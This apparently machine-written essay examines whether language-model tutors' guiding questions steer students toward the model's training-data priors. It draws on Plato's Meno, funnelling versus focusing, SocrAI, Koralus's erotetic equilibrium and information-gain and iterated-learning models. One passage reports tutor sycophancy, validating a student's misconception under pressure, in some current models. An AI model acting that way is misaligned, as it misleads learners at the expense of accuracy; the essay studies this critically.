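# How the guiding questions of language-model tutors reflect the model's training data

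## The claim and its terms

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and many students now use them as tutors. Some tutoring systems simply explain. Designers of others instruct the model to hold back the answer and teach by asking questions. This style is called Socratic, after the Greek philosopher who examines other people's beliefs by questioning them in Plato's dialogues. A typical instruction, from the evaluation *Discerning minds or generic tutors?* (2025), allows the tutor one guiding question per turn, which should help the student "gradually approach the correct answer".

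The rules given to a language-model tutor do not contain the correct answer. Unless someone supplies it, the model has to produce it, and it also has to choose the questions that lead there. It can draw only on its training and what the student has typed. The claim is therefore that the tutor's questions tend to lead a learner back to the model's own default answers rather than to truths that people have established by other means.

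Francesca Rossi raises a related worry in *The Maieutic Machine*, an essay in favour of AI that asks questions. She concedes that an AI's questions would not be neutral, and that people may find steering by question harder to notice than steering by statement. Her worry is about steering toward conclusions that a designer or provider prefers. The claim about training data is stranger, because the steering would come from the statistics of the text and would not require anyone to prefer a conclusion.

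### How a model comes to have a prior

Developers make a language model in two phases. In pre-training, the model predicts how a document continues, and an algorithm compares the prediction with the real continuation and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the next prediction slightly better. After trillions of such predictions, the developers have a base model. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes base models as extremely good predictors of their training text, and points out that good prediction takes more than familiarity with phrasing, since a model needs some understanding of multiplication to continue a worked solution of 347 × 28. In post-training, developers adjust the model further on dialogues between a user and an assistant to make the assistant's replies more helpful and accurate.

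The training distribution is the range and relative frequency of texts, opinions and methods in all this data. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) fully documents the training distribution for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. Of the 5.93 trillion tokens (word pieces) in the main pre-training mix, 76.1% come from web pages, 13.6% from academic PDFs and 6.9% from computer code. Wikipedia and its sister site Wikibooks together supply 0.04%.

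These shares reflect the team's selection and weighting, so they don't show the proportions of human writing as a whole. The team kept only English web pages, removed spam and duplicates, scored the rest for quality, and then weighted the sources with test results in mind. Web pages with mathematical teaching content made up 34 billion tokens in the team's original pool and 152 billion in the final mix, so training went over that material more than four times on average. General web text shrank from 8.14 trillion tokens to 4.51 trillion. Such a mix will include many instances of a method that appears on thousands of English homework pages, but is unlikely to include an argument that people have conducted mostly in Bengali.

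The word "prior" comes from Bayesian statistics, where it means the probability someone gives a claim before looking at the evidence. For a model, it means the answer or method the model favours before the conversation has given it any evidence. If a question *q* has a fixed list of possible answers, the prior is a set of numbers, *P*(*a* | *q*), one for each answer *a*. Anyone with access to the model's raw output scores can compute these numbers exactly, as *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) does. Without that access, one can estimate them by asking the model the same question a hundred times in fresh conversations and counting how often it gives each answer.

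It is less clear how far the comparison with Bayesian statistics holds. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) had models predict the flips of biased coins. Before seeing any flips, the models often favored one side. After seeing a run of flips, they revised their predictions roughly as Bayes's rule prescribes, and the remaining errors came mainly from their poor initial predictions. A verbal description of the coin's bias influenced the models less than the flips did. But coin flips are a very simple case, and *From Drift to Coherence* treats it as an open question whether a model's predictions in general amount to coherent updating from one hidden prior. The claim about tutors requires only that the model have a default answer before the student says anything.

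Defaults can also influence a model's output when a task has exactly one right answer. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) predicted from the nature of next-word training that a model should do worse on such a task when the right answer is an improbable piece of text. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the hidden message was a probable sentence, and 13% of the time when it was an improbable string of words. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found the same tendency, though weaker, in o1, an early OpenAI model with special training for reasoning. Both models are now old, and the percentages will not carry over to current ones.

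Post-training also changes the prior. In Marks and colleagues' account, which they are unsure is complete, it refines one character, the Assistant, out of the many that a base model can imitate. A tutor's default answer may therefore be the opinion that a polite, well-read assistant would probably voice, rather than the most common opinion on the web. Whether models hold such opinions consistently has to be measured.

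### Open, guiding and leading questions

A guiding question is one that a tutor asks to move the learner's reasoning forward instead of stating the answer. Guiding questions vary widely in how much of the answer they contain. For example, a student might write that a higher minimum wage would help the poor and ask whether that is right. Economists have argued over this for decades, mainly over how many jobs an increase would eliminate.

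A tutor could reply with an open question, one that invites the student's own reasoning and favours no answer, such as "What makes you think it would help them?" If the student says that her aunt's pay went up when the legal minimum did, the tutor could ask, "How could you find out whether your aunt's case is typical?" She may then turn to wages, prices, working hours or job counts, and the tutor has not decided which.

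The tutor could instead ask, "Who pays for the higher wage, and what could they do about it?" She answers that employers pay, and that they might raise prices, accept less profit or hire fewer people. She makes progress faster than she did with the open question. The tutor has picked the topic, and one could object that bringing up costs is already partly an argument, but she can still answer the question in several ways.

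A tutor could answer a student's question about the minimum wage by asking, "When something gets more expensive, people buy less of it. So what happens to the number of staff a café hires when wages go up?" The student says it falls. "And who goes first?" She says the least skilled. "So does the policy help the poor?" These are leading questions, which are guiding questions whose wording or presuppositions favour one answer. The student stated every conclusion herself, but the conclusions rest on a premise she never examined, that demand for labour responds to price the way demand for coffee does. Economics textbooks also contain a model in which one dominant employer holds pay below what workers are worth to it. A tutor could draw an equally smooth series of questions from that model, such as "If the only big employer in town can underpay people, what does a legal minimum change?" Nothing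 in the student's message favours one series over the other. If a language model uses the first far more often, its training is the obvious place to look for the reason.

Papers use these terms differently. In *MUSE*, a simulation of programming tutors, Cen and Sonkar (2026) call "What have you tried so far?" a leading question, though it is an open question by the definitions above.

### Funnelling and focusing

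Mathematics teachers knew this problem long before chatbots. In 1994 the education researcher Terry Wood described two patterns of classroom talk. In funnelling, the teacher uses leading questions to bring students to a solution procedure fixed in advance, usually the teacher's own. In focusing, the teacher draws students' attention to the critical aspects of the math problem and lets their thinking direct the discussion.

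Herbel-Eisenmann and Breyfogle (2005), in *Questioning Our Patterns of Questioning*, show funnelling in a real lesson. A teacher asks eighth-graders for the slope of the line through (0, 0) and (4, 1), and nobody answers. The teacher then asks for the rise (1), the run (4) and finally the slope (1/4), which the class recites in unison with the teacher. The equation of the line follows soon after. They quote Wood's comment that in such exchanges the student "needs to know only how to respond to the surface linguistic patterns". In the alternative they wrote, the teacher responds to the same silence by asking what the students think of when they hear the word "slope". One student says the angle of the line, another remembers measuring staircases at school, and the class discusses steep stairs and works out the same fraction.

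Another of their lessons shows how funnelling can lose a student's own method. The class knew that a line had slope 1.5 and passed through (5, 9.5), and needed to find where it crossed the vertical axis. A student called Becky proposed typing y = 1.5x into the calculator, although she knew this was the wrong line. At x = 5 it gives 7.5, which is 2 less than the real line's 9.5, so the real line crosses the axis at 2. The method is sound and had not come up in the class before. Her teacher could not follow it at first and asked her to explain until everyone could. A teacher who funnelled would have led her back to the textbook procedure, which gives the same answer.

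Funnelling is not always bad teaching. Herbel-Eisenmann and Breyfogle allow that the first slope lesson might count as scaffolding, or temporary support for a beginner, if the teacher explains why these questions matter and gradually stops asking them.

Telling the two patterns apart is also harder than the examples suggest. For *Computationally Identifying Funneling and Focusing Questions in Classroom Discourse* (Alic, Demszky and colleagues, 2022), three trained raters labelled each of 2,348 exchanges from primary-school mathematics lessons. When an exchange contained a mathematical follow-up question, the raters' agreement about which kind it was had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.318, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Counts of leading questions in a chatbot's output probably contain some of the same noise. Alic and colleagues offer a useful test, which is that a funnelling question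 narrows the range of likely replies. "What's the rise?" fits because almost any reply to it will be a number.

Tutoring software has mostly used funnelling. *Automatic Generation of Socratic Subquestions for Teaching Math Word Problems* (2022) describes its own method as similar to funnelling. The term "Focus" can be misleading, because in *MathDial* (2023), a widely known collection of tutoring dialogues, it means directing the student toward the solution without giving it away, which is close to the opposite of Wood's focusing.

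### Drift toward the prior, and sycophancy

Suppose that a model, before any discussion, gives a 70% probability that a moderate rise in the minimum wage eliminates many jobs. A student starts at 30%. The model tutors her for ten minutes by asking questions, neither of them cites a study or a figure, and she ends at 60%. This is an example of drift toward the prior, which is the movement of a dialogue, or of the learner's view, toward the model's prior without new evidence for it.

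The student in the example may have changed her mind because the questions reminded her of something she already knew, which would be good reasoning, or because they steered her toward a conclusion. We can't tell which from her numbers before and after. It would help to know whether the same style of questioning, aimed at the opposite conclusion, would have changed them just as much.

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy, so the model moves toward the learner's view. In *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) define sycophancy in tutoring as validating a misconception under pressure from the student, who may say "my notes say I'm right" or "please don't tell me I'm wrong". They distinguish this from plain factual error because a sycophantic tutor had reason to correct the student but backed off. Tests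 have found this behavior in some current models.

People compare drift to sycophancy because in both the dialogue reaches a conclusion for reasons other than evidence. In drift the conclusion depends on what the training data made probable, while in sycophancy it depends on what the student believed at the start and how hard she pushed. Training also contributes to sycophancy. Kasneci and Kasneci trace it partly to post-training on human preferences, which can reward agreeable replies over accurate ones, but the model learns from this to agree whatever the subject.

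The difference matters for remedies. A tutor trained to stand firm gives in less often, but it also stands firm when its prior is wrong and the student is right. Calling a tutor sycophantic presupposes a known correct answer. Kasneci and Kasneci include one in every test item. The minimum wage debate has no such answer, so a tutor that gives ground to a student may simply be open-minded.

### The four steps

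The claim is really a chain:

1. The model has a prior on the question, from its training.
2. The questions it asks reflect that prior.
3. The learner moves with the questions.
4. The result departs from the truth.

Training data can influence a learner through a tutor's questions only if every link in the chain holds. *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026), a study of tutoring on mathematics problems, put the correct answer in the model's instructions and used a separate script to judge whether the student's equation was right. The model's prior could therefore affect only how it led the student to that answer. A model with a firm prior might still ask only open questions, or a learner might notice a leading question and reject its premise. Evidence for one link is also weak evidence for the next. A survey that finds political opinions in a model doesn't show that they affect its questions,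 let alone what learners believe.

The last step depends most on the subject. In school arithmetic the model's prior is mostly correct, because the training text is full of correct worked examples and developers can check answers automatically in post-training. Ettinger and colleagues report that their strongest model scores 96.2% on MATH, a set of competition problems much harder than school arithmetic. A tutor that leads a child toward such a prior leads her to the right answer, though she may lose a method of her own, like Becky's.

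The same model scores 30.9% on PopQA, a set of short factual questions, many of them about obscure people and works. None of the ten models in that comparison scores above 37.2%. They are modest in size, and a model that can search the web would presumably do better, but the gap shows how much a prior's reliability depends on how well the training text covers the subject. A model may have a default answer even to a poorly documented question, and the student can't tell from the form of a guiding question that this answer is close to a guess. New questions raise a similar problem, because Olmo 3's web training data ends in December 2024. If a law changed the following spring, the model's prior is still the old law.

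Contested questions are harder still, because there is no agreed answer to compare a student's conclusion with. Researchers can observe whether students who began with different views end up with the same one, but this narrowing of opinion may or may not be an error. If the model's prior roughly matches what economists have concluded from decades of data, a student who starts with a hunch and moves toward that prior has come closer to the truth, though for poor reasons. Whether the dialogue harmed her then depends on what she would have concluded with a tutor who asked open questions, or with no tutor.

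## Philosophical arguments about whether a questioner can be neutral

A tutor has to choose which questions to ask, and it may leave out what the student needed. Philosophers since Plato have debated whether anyone can make this choice without pushing the student toward an answer, though they mostly had human questioners in mind. Their arguments can show whether a tutor's questions have to reflect its own views, but measuring how often a language model leads students astray requires experiments.

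### The slave boy in the *Meno*

In Plato's dialogue *Meno*, Socrates claims that learning is recollecting what the soul already knew. To demonstrate this, he calls over one of Meno's slaves, a boy who has never studied geometry, and tells Meno to watch whether Socrates teaches the boy or only asks him questions. Socrates draws a square with sides 2 feet long, which has an area of 4 square feet, and asks the boy how long the sides of a square with twice that area would be.

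The boy says 4, because he thinks double the area needs double the side. Socrates extends the drawing and has him work out the new area, which is 16. The right length must lie between 2 and 4, so the boy tries 3. That gives 9, and he needs 8. He admits that he doesn't know. Socrates then puts four copies of the original square together and draws a diagonal across each, so that the diagonals form a tilted square in the middle. The boy agrees that each diagonal cuts its square in half. He counts four halves inside the tilted square, each with an area of 2, and gets 8, so the diagonal is the side he was looking for.

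Socrates's question about three times three exposes the boy's error without telling him what to think instead, and the boy can check the answer by counting squares. But the diagonal is Socrates's idea. Nothing the boy has said suggests it, and he could not find its length by trying numbers, because 2√2 (about 2.83) is neither a whole number nor a fraction. Socrates makes the search harder by asking for a length in feet, and only later invites the boy to point to a line instead. Once Socrates draws the diagonal, though, the boy can confirm that it works by counting the half-squares himself.

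Readers disagree about whether Socrates teaches the boy in Plato's *Meno* by questioning him. Bertrand Russell, in *A History of Western Philosophy* (1945), thought he did, and remarked that a judge would disallow such leading questions. Gregory Vlastos, in *Anamnesis in the Meno* (1965), took recollection to mean essentially any advance in understanding that comes from seeing logical relationships. The boy can make such an advance no matter who asks the questions. Gail Fine, in *Inquiry in the Meno* (1992), also defends Socrates, arguing that the boy uses his own judgement in answering. His two wrong answers are some evidence for this, since he would not have given them if he were only repeating what Socrates believed. Socrates himself says only that the boy has true opinions so far, as if in a dream, and will come to know if someone asks him the same things many times and in many ways.

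Russell also pointed out that Socrates could not have led the boy to remember when the Pyramids were built. This point matters more for tutoring than the dispute about the word "teach". The boy could test a claim about squares with a drawing, so a badly chosen question would probably have done him little lasting harm. A student who wonders whether a minimum wage eliminates jobs can't test that by thinking. If her tutor brings up only the reasons employers might cut staff, she can follow every step and still not know how many employers do.

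### An assistant with rules but no values

Lara and Deckers (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, proposed a machine that would make people better at moral reasoning by questioning them. They rejected machines that decide for people. They also rejected advisers that work out what a person should do from the values that person has chosen, because the person never has to examine those values. Their assistant would start from the user's own answer to a moral problem and ask questions such as "What makes you think that?" and "What do you mean with this word?" It would check facts, definitions and logic, and the user would make the final decision. They say the machine would need algorithms to keep it from favouring particular values or ethical theories, but don't explain how these would work.

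Lara (2021) develops the idea in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement* and names the assistant SocrAI. He separates substantive values, which say what is good or right, from procedural ones such as consistency and respect for evidence. SocrAI would have only procedural values. In his view, this makes it more neutral than a human teacher, whose evolved emotions are biased.

All such proposals face the objection that the assistant still has to choose which questions to ask, and a language model makes that choice using what it absorbed in training. Lara and Deckers make a point that supports this objection, though they don't apply it to their own assistant. In arguing that machines can't be moral agents, they say that someone who denies that consistency is good makes no logical error, and that a computer will rely on consistency only if someone has programmed it to. The assistant therefore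 has at least one value built in. Lara could accept this, since he explicitly commits SocrAI to what he calls minimal and open rationality, and few people want to be inconsistent.

Some of the other rules are harder to accept as neutral. Suppose a user defends one action because it makes people happier, and another because it respects a person regardless of the consequences. Lara and Deckers want the assistant to point out the conflict and ask for a further criterion that reconciles the two judgements. But some philosophers hold that morality consists of several basic duties with no principle above them. W. D. Ross, whose theory Lara and Deckers mention elsewhere, is the best-known example. The assistant would keep treating the considered view of a follower of Ross as a gap in his reasoning, but it would find no such gap in the answers of a utilitarian, who judges everything by its effect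 on well-being. Neither paper discusses this case.

Another of Lara and Deckers's sample questions is "Do you know that this is not a common value?" They say the assistant should not be biased toward common sense, and should only make users think harder where they depart from it, but the effect is still uneven. In 1820, when few people thought women should vote, such an assistant would have made a woman who wanted the vote defend her view again and again, and would not have questioned her neighbour who didn't want it. Lara and Deckers object to machines that make our moral decisions because such machines would freeze the values of their time, and they mention nineteenth-century views about women. Their own assistant would make moral progress more tiring but would not prevent it, because the woman could hear the question and keep her view. If the assistant is a language model, "common" will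 also tend to mean common in its training data.

Lara considers a different objection, that an assistant with no substantive values would only train people to argue well for any conclusion, as the sophists of ancient Athens supposedly did. He replies that the procedural rules are more demanding than they look, because being consistent, precise and faithful to the facts would require people to abandon many widely accepted moral positions. Several incompatible positions would survive, and the assistant would present as wide a range of these as possible.

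This reply answers the charge of emptiness but makes the worry about neutrality worse. When rules eliminate many popular positions, it matters a great deal who applies them, and in Lara's design SocrAI itself judges whether the user's answers meet the standard. Lara and Deckers would have the assistant ask, where appropriate, "Are you aware that your assertion has no scientific basis?" An economics tutor could ask this of a student who says that a minimum wage helps the poor, or of one who says that it reduces employment. Economists have published evidence for both claims. A tutor that asked only one of these students would be taking sides, even though the rule it followed was neutral.

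Lara also wants users to practise imagining how other people think and feel, using virtual reality. He anticipates the objection that this pushes users toward caring about others, and answers that one can understand a feeling without wanting to do anything about it. That seems right, but the assistant must also choose whose feelings to show. In an argument about eating meat, it could show the user the situation as a farmer or a pig sees it, and much of the argument is about whether the pig's point of view counts.

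Both papers appeared before language-model tutors were in wide use. Lara names GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, as a promising basis for SocrAI, but he wrongly writes that, unlike other models, it needs no pre-training on a large body of text to perform a specific task. OpenAI pre-trained GPT-3 on hundreds of billions of tokens, though the model could often perform a particular task without further training. A system with no pre-training would have no prior from such text, so someone who believed this about GPT-3 could easily take an assistant with neutral rules to be a neutral assistant. Lara does say that GPT-3 and similar systems would need significant changes, because their developers aimed at convincing output.

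One of his precautions would let the user pause at any time and ask where the information behind a question came from and what authority it has. This would help when the assistant has looked up a statistic. It would help less with the choice of question, because a language model usually can't identify the training documents that made one question more likely than another, and any explanation it gives is also a product of its training.

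### Learning from a questioner who may be wrong

The objection assumes that it matters where a question comes from. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024) give a reason to doubt this in *Rage against the authority machines*. They distinguish authority machines, which tell people what is right, from inspiration machines, which prompt people to work it out. A belief I hold on authority is only as good as the authority, but if a remark makes me see something for myself, it doesn't matter much who made it.

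Landes and colleagues give the example of a biologist, Sonja, whose colleague Rahij always greets her with the same joke, that she messed up the statistics in her new paper. One day the joke makes her think back to her draft, and she finds a real mistake that Rahij knew nothing about. They argue that people can similarly learn moral truths from a language model whether or not it has any expertise or sincere beliefs. They conclude that Lara and Deckers's assistant is the most promising design.

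Like the slave boy, Sonja can check for herself, in her case by opening her file. But Landes and colleagues don't discuss selection, the choice of which topics to raise. If all of Sonja's colleagues joked about her statistics and none ever mentioned how she collected her samples, she would end up with excellent statistics and perhaps a worthless study, even though she had discovered every correction herself. A tutor's prior could influence a student in the same way, even if the tutor said nothing false and the student thought through every step.

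Landes and colleagues say that the design of a moral adviser is not neutral, and that a pointed question can assert a moral claim, as when a machine asks a diner whether she is sure she wants steak instead of vegan pizza. They suggest "why might you choose the vegan pizza over the steak?" as the open-ended alternative. By the definitions used for tutors, however, this question is still mildly leading, since it asks only for reasons to choose the pizza.

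In another story from Landes and colleagues, Sonja has again made a mistake, and Rahij jokingly asks whether she ran the right statistical tests. She laughs and does nothing. Then Billy, who is trained in statistics, asks the same question, and she has good reason to check. Landes and colleagues use the story to show that an inspiration machine needs some standing with its users, though not so much that they simply obey it. But Sonja still relies on Billy to tell her what is worth doubting, even if she doesn't take his word for the answer, and they only partly address this difficulty. A student who trusts a tutor to raise the important issues relies on it in the same way, and because she is never asked to believe anything, she may not notice.

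### Several questioners

In *AI Moral Enhancement*, Volkman and Gabriels (2023) propose replacing the single neutral questioner with several AI interlocutors, each trained in a different "wisdom tradition" to give it its own point of view. They object that proposals for an all-knowing moral machine presume we already know many things we are still working out, and they think this presumption creates difficulties even for more modest assistants. They expect the variety of interlocutors to preserve pluralism.

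This answers part of the objection, because partiality does less harm when the learner can see it. A student who heard both opposing series of questions about the minimum wage, each from a different tutor, would have to ask how to decide between them. If she had only one of the tutors, she might never realize there was anything to decide.

Making the interlocutors different enough is difficult. A developer could easily produce a Stoic and a Confucian by instructing one model to play both parts. They would probably use different vocabulary and cite different books, but the model's prior would still influence which objections each of them raised. Separate training, which Volkman and Gabriels have in mind, should make them differ more. They would still not be independent if they all started from the same base model, and even separately built models might share many of their errors. Someone also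 has to choose which traditions to include, and a mainly oral tradition would provide little text to train on.

### Koralus and erotetic equilibrium

Koralus (2025) gives the most developed defence of AI questioning in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*. He worries about AI assistants that steer people's choices by deciding how to present the options, and wants AI to help people find the truth for themselves, as a good philosophy tutor does. He needs to explain how a machine can change someone's mind while leaving the new view their own.

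Koralus's answer is a state he calls erotetic equilibrium ("erotetic" means having to do with questions). A person's judgement is in equilibrium if she would still hold it, by her own standards, whichever questions she considered from an appropriate range. A question that helps her toward this state leaves her in charge of her own views, whether she thought of it herself or got it from a machine. Koralus gives the example of people who think that knowledge is justified true belief. They are asked whether someone knows the time if she looks at her watch at noon and correctly believes that it is noon, but the watch is broken and only happens to show the right time. Most say no and give up the definition. Someone else's question changed their minds, but they made the judgement about the watch themselves.

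The objection applies to the words "appropriate range". Suppose a tutor asks only some of the questions in that range. A judgement that holds up under those questions may still fail when someone asks one of the others. Until that happens, the student feels just as she would if she had reached real equilibrium. If a model's training determines which questions the tutor asks, then her sense of having thought the matter through is also partly a product of that training.

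Koralus comes close to conceding this when he describes a human tutor. The tutor's own view, he writes, "will certainly guide what particular range of questions will be explored". At a minimum, the tutor makes sure the student faces the questions that the tutor thinks this view answers best. So the questions reflect the tutor's prior even in his model of good practice. He replies that the student remains free to answer differently. In philosophy, a student and an adviser can disagree about the main point of a dissertation without anything having gone wrong, and a beginner often can't tell what the tutor believes.

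Although the student is free to disagree, hiding the tutor's view is a doubtful safeguard, because she can't correct for a view she doesn't know.

Koralus also argues that the way a choice is framed matters less than people suppose. He is responding to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who holds that nudging people is inevitable because every choice comes in some frame. According to Koralus, researchers have struggled to produce framing effects that make a significant difference, and many choices can be framed in many equivalent ways with about the same results. He cites evidence that experienced traders are less prone to the endowment effect, the tendency to value something more because you own it. He also cites an analysis in which no evidence for nudging remained after correction for publication bias, the tendency for positive results to be published more often.

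If this is right, a tutor probably can't influence a student much by rewording a question without changing its content. But asking about an employer's power instead of an employer's costs does change the content, because each question introduces facts and mechanisms that the other leaves out. Koralus's own theory depends on such questions affecting what people think, since otherwise the broken watch could not overturn a definition of knowledge. And the evidence about traders concerns people with experience, which a student usually lacks.

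Koralus's other reply is that we need only seek equilibrium "weakly", by responding to questions when they arise. Nobody can consider every question, and someone who tried would never decide anything. A person enjoying dinner with friends has no duty to wonder whether there is a better table elsewhere, and a scientist can ignore the possibility that an evil demon is faking her data. This standard is sensible for the learner, but it can't defend the tutor, who strongly influences which questions arise. A student who responds honestly to everything she is asked meets the standard, but she may never have heard the question that would have changed her mind.

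Koralus wants the range of questions to come from communities of people who study a subject, not from the machine. He says these communities develop a shared sense of which questions a serious view must address, even when they disagree about the answers. He calls such a structured set of questions an inquiry complex. Users would choose among complexes from different communities and keep control of their own systems, and the complexes would change as the communities learned. He also requires that the system itself aim at truth, because sophists can ask questions without aiming at truth.

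This is the best answer to the objection in any of these proposals, because the list of questions no longer comes from the model's training. Labour economists could write down the dozen questions that should be put to any view of the minimum wage, and a developer could require the tutor to cover all of them. The model would still choose the order and wording, and decide when an answer was good enough to move on. Those choices matter, but a teacher could check a transcript against the list. If the developer instead relies on the model to generate the questions economists ask, their range again depends on the training data.

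The communities may have blind spots as well. Koralus admits that no one can fully settle which questions are appropriate, because any inquiry into that would itself need limits. He also notes that decentralization doesn't guarantee openness to new ideas. He hopes that many separate communities will correct one another over time, as researchers do in science.

An obvious defence of AI tutors is that human teachers aren't neutral either. Every teacher's questions, including Socrates's, reflect assumptions, so this alone can't disqualify a tutor. The defence is fair for a single conversation, and a student with one opinionated teacher may be worse off than a student with a chatbot. But teachers differ from one another, and a student meets a number of them over the years. Koralus warns that a centrally controlled AI system could pass everyone's learning through the same template, so that people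 would rarely examine the alternatives that its built-in picture of the world rules out. He mentions that models trained on the same datasets may be highly correlated, though his concern there is that outsiders could exploit them. The correlation would also mean that a student who switched chatbots might still not be asked the questions the first one left out.

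## Formal models of questioning and priors

Koralus observes that a tutor's own view guides its range of questions. Statisticians have a formal version of this idea, in which the question that would teach the asker the most depends on what the asker already believes. A second model describes what happens to a belief as learners pass it on by teaching one another. Both models are idealizations. A language model predicts text and need not compute either of them, so the formulas alone can't predict a chatbot's behaviour. They can help identify when a prior would determine the conclusion a dialogue reaches and when it would not.

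### The most informative question

Suppose a child writes 52 − 38 = 24. The right answer is 14, and her tutor can think of three explanations. In A, she borrowed a ten but forgot to reduce the 5 to 4. In B, she misread 52 as 62. In C, she used her own method of counting up from 38 and miscounted the tens. The tutor gives A and B a probability of 0.49 each, and C a probability of 0.02.

Entropy is a measure of how uncertain the tutor is. To compute it, one multiplies each probability *p* by the base-2 logarithm of 1/*p* and adds up the results. The unit is the bit. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, a certainty has 0, and the tutor's three explanations have 1.12. The expected information gain of a question is the entropy of the hypotheses before the answer, minus the entropy the questioner can expect to be left with afterwards:

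EIG(*q*) = H(*h*) − Σ *P*(*a* | *q*) H(*h* | *q*, *a*)

Here *h* stands for the hypotheses and H for entropy, and the sum runs over the possible answers *a*. *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (2025) applies this definition to language models that ask a user about an unclear task.

The tutor could ask, "Did you forget to change the 5?" With probability 0.49 the child says yes, and no uncertainty remains. With probability 0.51 she says no, which leaves B at 0.96 and C at 0.04, with an entropy of 0.24 bits. On average 0.12 bits remain, so the question provides about 1.00 bit of information. If the tutor instead asks, "Did you count up from 38?", it will almost certainly hear no and still have to decide between A and B. This question provides only about 0.14 bits. An efficient questioner therefore neglects C, even if C is what happened.

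Li, Chang and Garcia (2026) point out in *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* that, if the answers are reliable, the best yes/no question is the one whose two answers seem about equally likely. How likely they seem depends on the tutor's prior. A tutor that gave explanations A, B and C probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 would gain 0.72 bits by asking about C and only 0.47 by asking about A, so it would begin with the counting. Both tutors follow the same formula with the same child, but they ask different questions because their priors differ.

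If C is true, the tutor can still reach it by asking about A and then B, because the child will say no to both. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), in which a language model plays Twenty Questions, has the model ask directly about one of the possibilities when only two remain, because no other question could be more informative. But after the first "no", our tutor already assigns B a probability of 96%. If it stops asking at 95%, it will tell a child who read the problem correctly to read more carefully.

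Children also give wrong answers to questions about their own work. *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (2025), a study of a question-asking version of Battleship, includes in its formulas the chance that the person answering misreads the board or misunderstands the question. If one answer in ten is wrong, our tutor's question about C is worth 0.05 bits, while the question about A is still worth 0.53. Two "no" answers would then raise the probability of C only to 16%, so the tutor would have to keep asking for some time to find out what the child did.

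Elimination also can't reach an explanation that the tutor never considered. The tutor gives that explanation zero probability, so a question about it has no expected value. If the tutor considered only A, B and C, it will settle on C after ruling out A and B, even when the true explanation is something else. This may be the bigger problem for language models. The model in *From Prompts to Posteriors* proposes up to fifteen questions that would split its current list of possibilities roughly in half, and a separate calculation picks the most informative one. The calculation can't pick a question the model didn't propose, however informative it would have been.

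But the formula doesn't support leading questions. If the tutor asks, "How did you get 24?", and the child explains clearly, her answer distinguishes all three explanations and provides the full 1.12 bits, more than any yes/no question could. The tutor neglected C only because it was choosing among yes/no questions. The child may also say "I just did it", which provides no information. *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* notes that the true gain from a question depends on how people would answer it, which the questioner doesn't know. A model also has to estimate this, and its estimate comes from its training.

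The tutor learns almost nothing from a leading question, by contrast, because it can predict the reply, as with the question about the café's staff. Expected information gain describes questions meant to find out what the student thinks. Much Socratic tutoring falls outside this model because its questions are meant to lead her to an answer the tutor already has.

Language models don't reliably choose informative questions, according to Li and colleagues. They cite a 2025 benchmark in which a model must work out hidden logic circuits by testing them. The best reported model scored about 40%, though newer models may well do better. Their own experiment used Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024 that solved none of the circuit problems. After they trained it to imitate a program that keeps explicit probabilities and always asks the question with the highest expected gain, its success rate rose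 to 93%. The skill did not carry over to a kind of task missing from the training. So a model can learn to question efficiently, but ordinary training doesn't ensure it. A tutor's questions may reflect its prior in a much cruder way, by repeating what tutors in its training text usually ask. Finding out which questions it tends to ask requires examining its actual sessions.

### A chain of learners

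*Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) studies iterated learning, in which people learn a language from others who once learned it themselves. The first learner sees some data, such as a set of sentences, infers a hypothesis about the language behind them, and produces new sentences from that hypothesis. The next learner sees only these new sentences and does the same.

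Griffiths and Kalish assume that every learner starts with the same prior, updates it by Bayes's rule to get a posterior, and then samples a hypothesis from that posterior. A learner therefore adopts a hypothesis with a posterior probability of 0.7 in 70% of cases. Under these assumptions, they prove that the probability that a late learner adopts a given hypothesis equals its prior probability, whatever the first learner saw.

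The proof begins by showing that the prior, once reached, stays put. Suppose that a learner holds each hypothesis *h* with exactly its prior probability *P*(*h*). The data *d* that she produces then have the probability *P*(*d*) = Σ *P*(*d* | *h*) *P*(*h*), added up over all hypotheses. The next learner sees *d* and adopts *h* with the posterior probability *P*(*d* | *h*) *P*(*h*) / *P*(*d*). To find how often she adopts *h* overall, we multiply this by *P*(*d*) and add up over all possible data:

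Σ *P*(*h* | *d*) *P*(*d*) = Σ *P*(*d* | *h*) *P*(*h*) = *P*(*h*)

*P*(*d*) cancels, and the probabilities of all possible data under one hypothesis sum to 1. So if one generation matches the prior, every later generation does too.

Each learner's hypothesis depends only on the previous learner's, so the sequence is a Markov chain. By a standard theorem, such a chain settles into a single long-run distribution from any starting point if it can get from every state to every other and doesn't cycle through them at fixed intervals. We already know a distribution that the chain leaves unchanged, so the chain must settle into that one. The condition can fail, for example if two languages have no sentence in common and nobody ever makes a mistake, in which case every generation would speak the first learner's language.

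Intuitively, the result holds because the original data influence the chain only at the beginning, while the prior influences every learner in it.

Suppose a chain of learners chooses between two hypotheses, A and B. All of them give A a prior of 0.8, but B is true. Each learner sees one observation, which has a 75% chance of pointing to the hypothesis that produced it. An observation pointing to B lowers the probability of A from 0.80 only to 0.57, and one pointing to A raises it to 0.92. The first learner's observation comes from the world, where B is true, so the chance that she adopts A is 0.75 × 0.57 + 0.25 × 0.92 = 0.66. Each later learner's observation comes from the hypothesis the previous learner adopted. The chance of adopting A is 0.78 for the second learner and 0.80 for the third, which is about the same as the prior, so the truth has almost no influence on what the third learner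 believes.

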